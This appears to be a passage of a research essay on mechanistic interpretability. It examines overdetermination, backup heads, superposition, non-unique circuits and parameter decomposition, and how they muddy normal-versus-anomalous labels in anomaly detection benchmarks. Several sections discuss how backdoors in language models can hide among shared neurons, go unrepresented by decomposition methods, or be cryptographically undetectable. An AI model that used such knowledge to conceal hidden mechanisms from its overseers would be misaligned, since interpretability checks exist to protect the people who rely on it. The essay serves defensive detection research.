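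Halpern doubts that anyone can prove a definition of causation is right, as opposed to useful, and researchers are still proposing new ones. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) tests for ordinary dependence within simplified versions of the story, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) generalises the idea of holding actual features fixed. But in the two bottle cases, the definitions developed to replace Lewis's simple test mostly agree that Suzy alone is responsible if her stone hits first, and that no single thrower is responsible if both hit together.

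### Why testing one component at a time misses pairs

Mueller applies the bottle example to neurons. Suppose that neurons A₁ and A₂ both raise the activation of a third neuron, B, and that either alone can bring B close to its maximum. When both are active, B is only slightly more active than with one. Ablating either one alone barely changes B, because the other still drives it. A researcher who tests neurons one at a time may therefore conclude that neither matters. A₁ and A₂ can even respond to different things. One might detect geographical terms and the other political terms, while both help to predict the names of countries.

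In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a toy transformer that shows how such pairs differ from others. Two attention heads feed a unit that acts as an AND, OR or ADDER gate, depending on its formula. In the AND and OR versions, each head outputs 1; in the ADDER version, the heads output 1 and 1.5. The unit outputs the values below, where x is the sum of the two heads' outputs and ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

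| Gate | Formula | Both heads on | First only | Second only | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

As with the copper and Lima beliefs, noising one head at a time misses the inputs of the OR gate, and denoising one at a time misses those of the AND gate. Either procedure reveals both inputs of the ADDER gate. Chen and colleagues use these differences to classify connections in real models. They assign a connection to an AND gate if only noising detects it, to an OR gate if only denoising does, and to an ADDER gate if both do.

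Another way to tell the gates apart is to remove both heads and compare the loss with the sum of the losses from removing each one:

interaction = loss(both) − loss(first) − loss(second)

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the toy AND gate, 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the OR gate, and 2.5 − 1 − 1.5 = 0 for the ADDER gate. A positive interaction therefore suggests redundancy. A negative one suggests that the components need each other, as when a later head depends on an earlier one. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which traces why language models state too much confidence in their answers, found a negative interaction. Ablating ten components together had a much larger effect than ablating any one, but a markedly smaller effect than the sum of the ten separate effects.

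Automated circuit searches mostly use noising, which misses one or both of the connections into an OR gate. A search that removes connections one at a time deletes the first of the pair, because the output doesn't change, and keeps the second, because the output now depends on it, so the order of the search determines which one survives. A faster method, which estimates each connection's effect while all the others remain on, finds neither. If a normal and an anomalous mechanism were each sufficient, a sequential search could return a circuit containing only the normal one or, in a different order, only the anomalous one.

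Mueller expects some researchers to say that missing a few components is acceptable when there are so many to test. He answers that networks may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would be systematic. This is a serious worry for anomaly detection, because an unusual mechanism that reaches the usual answer is the kind of component these tests overlook.

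Testing every combination would be thorough, but 21 heads already have more than two million subsets. Mueller recommends combining ablation with the opposite intervention, injecting a high activation into an inactive component, and suggests searching over sets of components where possible. Yan and Wei (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, reduce the computation such a search needs by intervening on components partially, which turns choosing a subset into a continuous optimisation problem. However, finding an influential set does not show whether its components work together, duplicate each other or include an inactive backup.

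### Backups inside language models

Preemption occurs in language models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case that Wang and colleagues reported in 2022. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a model should continue with "Mary". Attention heads called name movers normally help produce the name. When the researchers ablated a name mover, a backup head that had not been doing the task took over. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect.

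The backup compensates only partly. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, it restored about 70% of the original component's effect on the logits in the Hydra experiments. Researchers can therefore still find the main head by ablating it. To find the backup, they have to ablate the main head first and then look for components whose removal has begun to affect the output.

Ablation alone understates what the main head did, and the 2015 definition suggests a correction. Suppose that "Mary" leads the next candidate by 2 logits and that the main head adds 3 logits to that lead. If a researcher ablates the head and the backup restores 2.1, the lead falls to 1.1 and the answer stays the same. If the researcher also freezes the backup at its activation from the original run, the lead falls to −1 and the answer changes. Like holding BH at 0 for Billy's stone, freezing the backup prevents it from compensating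 in a way it didn't in the original run.

### Has anyone found true overdetermination?

Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models, although redundancy is common in networks and researchers had documented preemption. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

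*Representation in large language models* (2025) seems to contradict Mueller, since it calls overdetermination, or redundancy, ubiquitous in neural networks. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because Mueller also considers redundancy common but reserves "overdetermination" for cases in which a further active cause adds practically nothing. Both works agree that an unchanged output after an ablation does not prove that the ablated component was irrelevant.

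Chen and colleagues come closer to an answer by testing GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on the task with John and Mary. After sorting connections into gates, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's output probabilities shifted. They repeated this 30 times for each component. For gates they had classified as OR, removing one connection had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. ADDER gates also contributed most to the output, as we would expect from Mueller's caveat.

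This is good evidence of OR-like structure, but it does not establish overdetermination. An idle backup also produces an OR-like result when a researcher removes connections, and Chen and colleagues describe the connections as backups or as interchangeable. Distinguishing overdetermination from an idle backup would require checking whether both connections were active in the original run. The classification also requires the noising and denoising circuits to be about the same size, because otherwise the method mistakes some ADDER connections for AND or OR ones.

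Almost all the OR gates that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small receive connections from components with the same function. For example, several induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, feed one later head. If a label names the function, this redundancy doesn't affect it, because the label is the same whichever head carried out the function. A label becomes ambiguous only when the redundant routes belong to different mechanisms, such as arithmetic and deference to a hint.

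*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a language model with a specially designed feed-forward layer. Removing a single unit that distinguished function words from content words barely changed the model's predictions. Removing the direction that represented this distinction, which erased it from every unit at once, harmed them 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal size. Many units carried the same feature, so this is also duplication within a mechanism.

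*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on cases in which the picture contradicts what the model has learned about the world. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 attention heads were found to promote the answer from prior knowledge. In 85.5% of the examples where ablating the whole group changed the answer, ablating any single head did not. Each individual ablation still reduced the prior answer's lead by between 0.2 and 1.7 logits. The heads therefore made partial contributions that were insufficient alone, like votes in an election with a comfortable majority, so this was not overdetermination. The pattern was different in PaliGemma 3B, where the corresponding figure was 35.3% and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

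These later experiments found evidence of OR-like redundancy, but none shows two different mechanisms saturating the same component in a large language model when both are active and each is sufficient.

### Does it help that networks are continuous?

One could object that the example of stones and bottles is misleading, because a bottle either breaks or does not, whereas a network's components have effects of every size. If each mechanism moves the logits by a measurable amount, both can be detected. Mueller replies that continuous effects can still be redundant, and that researchers usually apply a threshold when they decide which components belong to a circuit.

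The first reply is correct for components that saturate. The OR gate in the toy transformer has a continuous formula, yet removing one head changes its output by exactly zero. But the reply does not cover components whose effects add. Researchers can detect those individually if they measure the logits, as the 21 heads in Qwen-VL show. Individual detection depends on whether the effects add, not on whether they are continuous. The second reply describes a habit that researchers could give up by reporting the size of each effect instead of a list of components.

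A threshold is harder to avoid when labelling an answer, because the model outputs one token or another. Suppose that 157 and 158 are the only candidates, and that only the arithmetic rules and the hint affect the choice, each giving 158 a lead of 3 logits. The combined lead is 6. Removing either mechanism halves it, so both are easy to detect in the logits. But 158 still wins after either removal, so the answer is overdetermined even though the logits are additive. Much of the effect would be hidden in the probabilities, because the probability of 158 falls only from 99.8% to 95.3%.

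Mueller's caveat is therefore less reassuring for labels than for circuit discovery. When the mechanisms' effects are additive, researchers can find both, but it doesn't follow that just one of them produced the answer.

### When one label is enough

Preemption supports a single label if researchers can show that the backup is idle. They can run the model without intervening and measure how much the suspected backup contributes to the answer, both directly and through later layers. If the contribution is below a stated threshold close to zero, they can freeze the backup as it was in that run, ablate the main mechanism and check that the answer changes. The usual doubts about ablation remain, because a network with its main mechanism off and its backup frozen is in a state it would not normally reach.

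The correct label can differ from the one a simple ablation suggests. Suppose a hint triggers a shortcut that suppresses the arithmetic rules and outputs 158. If researchers remove the shortcut, the rules produce 158 instead. The unchanged answer makes the original output look normal, but the correct label is "anomalous" because the shortcut produced it. Conversely, if the rules produced 158 and a route from the hint did not contribute, the correct label is "normal", even if that route would have produced 158 without the rules.

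Overdetermination does not support a single label. If both mechanisms contributed and each was sufficient, they are a joint cause under the 2015 definition, while each is a cause under the NESS test and the earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions. None of these identifies only one mechanism as the cause. A benchmark could record both mechanisms, divide the credit between them, or leave such inputs out. If it must label the output "normal" or "anomalous", it needs a convention, such as calling an output anomalous whenever an unusual mechanism was active and sufficient. A safety team might reasonably adopt that rule because it would rather investigate too many outputs than miss an anomaly, but the rule would not show which mechanism produced the answer.

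## Is there one correct list of mechanisms?

A benchmark can record both mechanisms behind an overdetermined answer only if it lists them separately. The examples so far included such a list, either a copper circuit and a Lima circuit or arithmetic rules and a hint. A trained network does not come with one, and researchers who write their own can run into two problems that look alike.

When several mechanisms act at once, as the copper and Lima beliefs do, a label should name them all. But one computation can also have several valid descriptions. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the neurons for odd and even results can also be described as a Fourier feature. Recording both descriptions would count one mechanism twice, so a benchmark should state which list of mechanisms it uses and check whether another reasonable list would change its verdicts.

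### Neurons that serve several functions

The simplest list would have one entry per neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons if each feature has its own pattern of activity across many neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, write the activations of a layer as

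a(x) = f₁(x)·φ₁ + f₂(x)·φ₂ + … + f_m(x)·φ_m

where f_k(x) is 1 if feature k is present in the input x and 0 otherwise, φ_k is the pattern for that feature, and m is larger than the number of neurons. The patterns overlap, so reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others. This interference stays small if only a few features are present at a time, a condition called sparsity.

Networks also have to compute with their features. Hänni and colleagues study a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of m yes-or-no inputs. A simple solution uses one neuron per pair, each working like the AND gate in the toy transformer, so a hundred inputs would need 4,950 neurons. The researchers instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, so that it fires when at least two of them are on. To check a particular pair, they average the outputs of the neurons connected to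 both inputs.

For example, a small invented layer detects five place names with four neurons. Each input is 1 if its word is present. Each neuron counts how many of its words are present and subtracts 1, with a minimum output of 0.

| Place name | Neurons connected to both words |
|---|---|
| New York | 1 and 2 |
| Hong Kong | 1 and 3 |
| Buenos Aires | 1 and 4 |
| San Marino | 2 and 3 |
| Costa Rica | 2 and 4 |

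The reading for a name is the average of its two neurons' outputs, and the layer reports any name with a reading above 0.75. Given "Hong Kong", neurons 1 and 3 both output 1, so Hong Kong has a reading of 1. New York, Buenos Aires and San Marino each share one of these neurons, so they have erroneous readings of 0.5, which are below the threshold. The layer gives the right result for any two words. But if "New" appears together with "Hong Kong", neuron 1 outputs 2, the reading for New York rises to 1, and the layer reports New York even though it isn't in the input.

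Setting neuron 3 to zero lowers the reading for Hong Kong to 0.5 when that name is present, and does the same for San Marino. The layer then misses both names but still detects the other three. Ablating neuron 3 therefore cannot separate the two functions.

Now suppose that the San Marino function is a backdoor and that the trusted set contains the other four names. "San Marino" activates neurons 2 and 3, but neuron 2 is also active on "New York" and neuron 3 on "Hong Kong", so the output looks normal if the mechanisms are neurons. If they are place-name detectors, the output counts as anomalous because no trusted name activates the San Marino detector. The number of active mechanisms also differs, with two neurons but only one detector.

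In real models, the circuits for different tasks also share many components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures how much accuracy a task loses when researchers ablate its own circuit, and compares this with the average loss from ablating the circuits of five other tasks. For circuits containing at least the top 5% of components, the two losses were mostly similar. In the Gemma-2 models, under one method of scoring components, the circuits for Boolean logic and the John-and-Mary task were identical. Smaller circuits could be more specific. In most models, the addition circuit mattered mainly for addition when it contained only the top 1% of components.

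### How many functions a layer can compute

Hänni and colleagues construct a network in which the number of neurons needed to handle all pairs of m inputs grows only as a power of log m, for a fixed error and a fixed limit on how many inputs are on. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes the technique as reusing the same weights for unrelated calculations, which works because sparse inputs rarely require two of those calculations at once.

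The errors are avoidable. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, give a construction that computes M chosen ANDs exactly, with a number of neurons proportional to √M · log M. They also prove that no network can do much better, because any network needs a number at least proportional to √(M log M). So n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n such functions, which for 1,000 neurons is more than 100,000 if we ignore the constant factor. The number of features that a layer can merely store may be exponential in n. These results concern Boolean functions with sparse inputs, so they indicate how long a list of mechanisms could be, but they don't give its length for any language model.

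Hänni and colleagues also prove that every pairwise AND can be read off, with small error, from a sufficiently wide untrained layer with random weights. A function can therefore be readable from a layer even if nothing later in the network uses it. A list of every readable function would include many that play no part in any answer.

Superposition makes individual neurons poor entries for a list of mechanisms, but a correct list may still exist. The place-name layer was built to compute five functions, and a list of those five describes it well. This example doesn't show whether a trained network also has a best list.

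### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the standards interpretability researchers use pick out a single explanation. They trained networks small enough to check the possibilities by brute force. Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. An explanation consists of an algorithm made of logic gates and its location in the network.

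They first ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each of these circuits, they assigned logic gates to the neurons in every way that matched the neurons' activity. This gave an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 altogether.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test a match, they took the value of an intermediate step from the run on one input and patched it into the run on another. The score is the fraction of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. They found 159 matches with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

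The totals probably overstate the variety. The search covered subnetworks of every size, so some of the 85 circuits presumably contain others. Some interpretations also differ only in cases that never arise. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations, and the first two differ only in what the output neuron computes. If P and Q are the two neurons it reads, it computes "not P" in one interpretation and "Q and not P" in the other. These give different results only when P and Q are both 0, which no input to the network produces. But such gaps in the data cannot explain all the variety, because the two algorithms passed a test that intervenes on the network.

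When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which learn to do many things, have fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues do not claim that their numbers carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained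 3,209 valid circuits.

A circuit with zero error is sufficient for the task when everything else is removed, but that doesn't show that it produced the answer in the intact network. Nor does the count show whether the 85 circuits are separate mechanisms or different ways of cutting a working subnetwork out of one computation.

### Do language models run several circuits for one task?

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that several largely separate circuits for the same task are present and active while GPT-2 runs normally. If so, an ordinary answer would have many mechanisms behind it, not just many descriptions of one mechanism.

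The researchers looked for "sheaves", their term for circuits that can still do a task when every other connection is set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. On the task with John and Mary, the two searches found sheaves with 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Each sheaf ranked the correct name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those that appear in either. On eight other benchmarks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%.

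These results are good evidence that two mostly different subnetworks can each do the task in isolation, but much weaker evidence that both do it when the whole model is running. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed the first sheaf and left everything else on, accuracy was 46.2%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The remaining network still had 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 connections, but these were not enough to do the task. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second sheaf works only when the connections around it are off. The search also rewards sheaves whose removal breaks the task, so it does not look for independent backups.

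The sheaves also have more in common than the low overlap suggests. In 20 searches with the penalty, 11 connections appeared every time. Each sheaf contains about 3% of the model's connections, so 20 unrelated sheaves would almost certainly have none in common. The 11 connections alone reached over 90% accuracy. Three of them, which lead from the input through the first feed-forward layer and one attention head to the output, reached 86.7%. Removing these three lowered the sheaves' average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that excluded them found no sheaf above 80%.

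Chen, Jin and colleagues reply that the three connections are not essential, because searches without them succeeded once the team split the task by the order of the names. But this split makes the task easier, because the answer is always the first name mentioned in one half and always the second in the other. A subnetwork could therefore get every prompt in its half right by choosing the name in that position, without working out which name occurs twice.

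The model does contain strong redundancy by the interaction measure from the previous section. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This redundancy could still come from an idle backup.

The paper also gives a proof that circuits are not unique. Roughly, if many connections each add a little to the logits, there are so many possible subsets of them that some very different ones have almost the same total. Thirty contributions have more than a billion subsets. The proof depends on effects adding up in this way and on the right answer leading by a clear margin. Under these assumptions, many subsets are each enough to produce the answer, which is compatible with a single computation that has more contributions than it needs. If a candidate who needs 30 votes receives 90, we can pick out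 three separate groups of 30 voters that would each have been enough, even though the voters were never divided that way.

Better evidence for several mechanisms would be that different inputs depend on different parts of the model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) proposes finding several circuits from the data, because averaging over all examples can merge distinct mechanisms into one circuit. In its experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, some circuits found on one group of examples failed on another variant of the task, and vice versa. In other cases, only one of the two circuits failed on the other's examples. For instance, a circuit found on problems with three operands also handled problems with two, but the two-operand circuit did not handle three. Listing two mechanisms is easier to justify when neither circuit can handle the other's examples than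 when the circuits merely share few connections.

### Splitting the weights into parts

The list of functions worked well for the place-name layer, but only because we knew the functions in advance. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) try to recover such a list from a trained network by dividing up its weights. In the place-name layer, the San Marino function uses four weights, which connect "San" and "Marino" to neurons 2 and 3. Setting these weights to zero removes that function and leaves the other four functions intact, which no ablation of whole neurons can do.

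Their method, parameter decomposition, treats all the weights of the network as one long list of numbers θ and writes it as a sum of parts,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each part can include weights from anywhere in the network. Braun and colleagues ask for parts with these properties:

- Faithfulness: the parts add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: on any input, as few parts as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output.
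- Simplicity: each part involves as little computational machinery as possible.

The five place-name detectors fit this description. Together they make up all the connection weights, one is enough for any single name, and each connects one group of words to one group of neurons. There can be five detectors with only four neurons because detectors can share a neuron.

To find such parts in a trained network, Braun and colleagues estimate how much each part affects the output on a given input and keep only the k parts with the largest estimated effects. They run the network with just these parts and adjust those parts to bring the output closer to the original. They also use penalties to make the parts simple and make them add up to the original weights. The method recovered, with small errors, the known mechanisms of three toy networks, one of which computed more functions than it had neurons.

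Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They set a stricter condition, that the parts an input supposedly doesn't need can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without harming the output. Suppose one part raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both might be classed as unused under a weaker test, but removing only one shifts the logit by 5. An earlier version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), tried such combinations at random, while the new version searches for the ones that harm the output most. Many of the resulting parts in the attention layers span several heads, so a list of heads would have missed them.

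For each input, parameter decomposition returns a set of active parts, which is close to the information needed for a mechanism label. A benchmark could call an output anomalous if it depends on a part that no trusted input requires. But the set depends on choices built into the method. In the version of Braun and colleagues, the researcher sets how many parts are active on average, and so partly chooses the number of active mechanisms. Two functions that always operate together can be treated as one part, which reduces the count, or as two simpler parts. The result depends on how heavily the method penalises complexity. Bushnaq and colleagues start with very simple pieces of single weight matrices and group them in a separate step, which they rarely needed for their analyses.

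The criteria can also leave out a mechanism when an output is overdetermined. Suppose a normal and an anomalous part are both active and feed an OR gate, so that each suffices alone. The smallest sufficient set then contains only one of them, and it could be either. A method that selects the fewest parts could therefore report a single mechanism, even though the two tie under the causal definitions in the previous section. If their effects add instead, a method that compares full output distributions can detect both.

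Anomaly detection also depends on the dataset's coverage, because the method learns its parts from the network's behaviour on that dataset. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in that dataset, nothing makes the method separate the backdoor into its own part, and the backdoor's weights could end up spread over ordinary parts or in the remainder.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* defines a network's mechanisms as a set of parts with the required properties. Bushnaq and colleagues more cautiously call such parts strong candidates for the "ground truth" mechanisms, and add in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists the relation between interpretation and truth as an open problem.

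### Does a label need a unique explanation?

Someone could accept all of this and still think it doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may only need to predict a network's behaviour or help someone control it. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which give different pictures of what is fundamental but make the same predictions. Likewise, nobody needs to choose between "not P" and "Q and not P" if the difference never affects anything we can observe.

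Where the differences do matter, further criteria may narrow the choice. One is to prefer the circuit with the fewest components, but this did not single out one explanation in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, who also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a quite different explanation. Requiring a closer match to the model's output seems to help more. Chen, Jin and colleagues used another search method on the John-and-Mary task and found that two circuits could overlap by as little as 6% when they only had to favour the right name. The lowest overlap was 34% when the circuits had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token, though the researchers suspect that some of the extra shared connections support the output in general and have little to do with the task.

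Another option is to treat equivalent explanations as one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Their test creates variants of each model by changing components outside the relevant circuit, then checks whether the internal representations of two models resemble each other as closely as those of variants of the same model. The test gives a score from 0 to 1 and doesn't require anyone to write the interpretations down.

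To calibrate the test, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and two count. The researchers built 100 networks for each program. Networks with the same program scored high. The average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the John-and-Mary task, the average was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and only 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

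The test requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so some of the uncertainty in circuit discovery carries over to its results. A score of 0.43 also doesn't settle whether sorting upwards and sorting downwards are one mechanism or two, because that has to be decided by the purpose of the comparison.

A benchmark with two labels needs only a weaker kind of equivalence. Two lists of mechanisms are interchangeable if they lead to the same verdict on every input in the benchmark. By this standard, many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted might be interchangeable. The neurons and the name detectors in the toy layer are not, because they lead to different verdicts on "San Marino". To catch backdoors, the benchmark should use the detectors, even though the list of neurons describes the run just as accurately.

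## When does a normal-versus-anomalous label have a definite meaning?

Existing benchmarks do not need a list of mechanisms. Their makers label each input by a feature that is easier to check than the model's computation, such as a name in the prompt, and assume that the computation changes with that feature. When this assumption holds, the label correctly describes how the model reached its answer, even if nobody has looked inside the network. The difficult inputs are those where the assumption fails or nobody can tell whether it holds.

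### What the labels record

In a backdoor benchmark, the label records whether the input contains the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies an idealised version of this as a game. An attacker modifies a function so that it behaves differently on one input, the trigger, and the same almost everywhere else. A defender then has to recognise the trigger when it appears. The label is always definite, because the attacker has to change the function's behaviour on the trigger. Even so, the defender may be unable to detect the trigger. Using a cryptographic tool for disguising programs, the paper shows that no efficient defence works for the broad class of functions that polynomial-size Boolean circuits can compute.

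Practical backdoor benchmarks lack the game's guarantee. The backdoor may fail on some inputs that contain the trigger, and it makes no difference on others. For example, if the attacker wants the output "airplane" and adds the trigger to a photo of an airplane, the classifier would probably have output "airplane" without the trigger.

In the second kind of benchmark, the label depends on which name appears in the prompt. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. Each model learns to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it mentions Bob. Under Bob's rules, for example, a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if its longitude is positive, and a sum is correct only if its first digit is one too high. Prompts with Alice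 count as normal and prompts with Bob as anomalous. Mallen and colleagues point out that in practice nobody would have labels for whether an example elicits a mechanism that tracks the truth.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) instead labels the state of the world. One of its four datasets consists of short Python programs about a vault that initially contains a diamond. A protector and a robber act on the vault, and three measurements then check its maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". A language model learns to predict these measurements. In one program, the robber takes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains and the protector has overwritten the code for the shine and description measurements. All three measurements are therefore positive although the diamond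 is gone. The researchers call this a fake positive, and call it a real positive when all three are positive and the diamond is still there.

These labels don't depend on the model, so they would all stay the same if a researcher swapped in a network that ignored the trigger or the name. Yet Jenner and colleagues, in defining the task in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, say that whether an input is normal or anomalous depends on the function being examined.

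In another of the Redwood datasets, the label depends on a state of the world, whether a program is correct, that may not affect the model's mechanism. One program in the dataset should add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, and the label is "fake positive" because the program is wrong. But a model that predicts the test results by working through the code could do exactly what it does for a correct program. Roger and colleagues acknowledge, as a limitation of this dataset, that a model may not need to compute whether the program is correct.

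### When Bob's rule gives the right answer

EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, describes Bob as someone who always uses the same fallible method, which sometimes gives the right answer.

| City | Alice: "Is it in the north?" | Bob: "Is its longitude positive?" |
|---|---|---|
| New York | yes | no |
| Sydney | no | yes |
| Tokyo | yes | yes |
| São Paulo | no | no |

New York and Sydney are disagreement inputs, on which the two methods give different answers. If the model says that Sydney is in the Northern Hemisphere when the prompt mentions Bob, its knowledge of geography did not decide the answer. Tokyo and São Paulo are agreement inputs. If the model places Tokyo in the north when the prompt mentions Bob, it may have used the longitude, the latitude or both, but the label is "anomalous" in every case.

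Whether both methods could be at work depends on what the model computes when Bob's name is in the prompt. To test whether the model still represents the correct answer, Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations and measured them by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question whose correct answer is yes than to one whose correct answer is no, counting a tie as half. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On hard questions, probes trained on the correct answers reached 0.862 on Bob's prompts and 0.867 on Alice's, so the correct answer was almost as easy to read from the activations on Bob's prompts, where the model had learned to answer by Bob's rule, as on Alice's.

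They also trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The model answers Alice's questions correctly, so such a probe could have learned to track either the truth or the model's upcoming output. In the middle layers, the probes usually still tracked the truth on Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between untruthful and truthful contexts, or 75% when the researchers trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. In later layers, the probes sometimes tracked the model's output instead.

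These results make it likely that at least part of the normal computation also runs on Bob's prompts. Another hint comes from EleutherAI's plots for questions about the sentiment of product reviews, where Bob's rule is to look for words on a list of positive words. In a middle layer, the plots partly separated agreement from disagreement inputs but did not separate Alice's prompts from Bob's. One explanation is that the model detects both the overall sentiment and the positive words, whichever name is in the prompt.

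A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Mallen and colleagues intervened on the activations along the directions their probes had found, but in the middle layers this had a relatively small effect on the answers. They suggest the effect may have been small only because the intervention put the model into unfamiliar states. So there is good evidence that the model often represents the right answer on Bob's prompts, but much weaker evidence that this representation contributes to its output.

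A model following Bob's arithmetic rule can decide whether 12 + 14 = 36 by working out the true sum, 26, raising its first digit by one, and comparing the result with 36. If it does this, it uses the ordinary adding machinery for all of Bob's sums, and only the step of raising the digit is anomalous. For "12 + 14 = 27", Alice and Bob both answer "False". The anomalous step still runs, changing the number the model compares with 27 from 26 to 36, but the answer would be the same without it.

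Before running their experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered a similar possibility, which they called the "Chameleon" hypothesis. It says that the model represents the truth, or the beliefs of some typical persona, in every context and then adjusts the output to fit the prompt. If so, asking whether Alice's or Bob's mechanism produced an answer is misleading, because Bob's includes most of Alice's. A benchmark would have to test whether the adjustment changed the answer. Mallen and colleagues also acknowledged that their hypotheses left out messier arrangements, including mixtures.

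The adversarial prompts that force a model to answer "170" raise the same uncertainty when 170 is the correct answer. Jenner, who raised this difficulty, added that wrong answers are more clearly unusual but may also be much easier to detect. A benchmark that keeps only wrong answers therefore has clearer labels but may be an easier test.

### How unclear labels affect a detector's score

Detection benchmarks also use the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. It doesn't require a threshold for flagging inputs, but it depends on the labels, so a wrong label can lower the AUROC of a detector that scored the input correctly.

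Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 inputs with the label "normal" and 1,000 with the label "anomalous". On 300 of the "anomalous" inputs, the normal mechanism carried the answer and the unusual one contributed nothing, so nothing about the computation that produced the answer distinguishes them from normal inputs. A perfect detector of mechanisms ranks the other 700 above every normal input. It gives the 300 the same range of scores as the normal inputs, so each of them wins half its comparisons on average. The result is

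AUROC = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

In general, if a fraction q of the "anomalous" inputs are really normal in this way, the perfect detector scores 1 − q/2. A detector that only recognised the trigger or the name would score 1, so the benchmark would rank it above the one that correctly identified the mechanism. A reader also cannot tell from a score of 0.85 whether the detector is perfect and the labels are faulty, or the labels are correct and the detector makes mistakes on inputs of every kind.

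Scoring agreement and disagreement inputs separately can help. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 "anomalous" inputs are agreement inputs, including all 300 of the doubtful ones. The perfect detector then scores 1 on disagreement inputs. On agreement inputs, it ranks 200 correctly and is at chance on 300, which gives (200 + 150)/500 = 0.7. Such a large difference would suggest that the normal mechanism often produced the answer when the two rules agreed. It would not prove this, since disagreement inputs might be easier to detect for some other reason.

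### What detectors have scored

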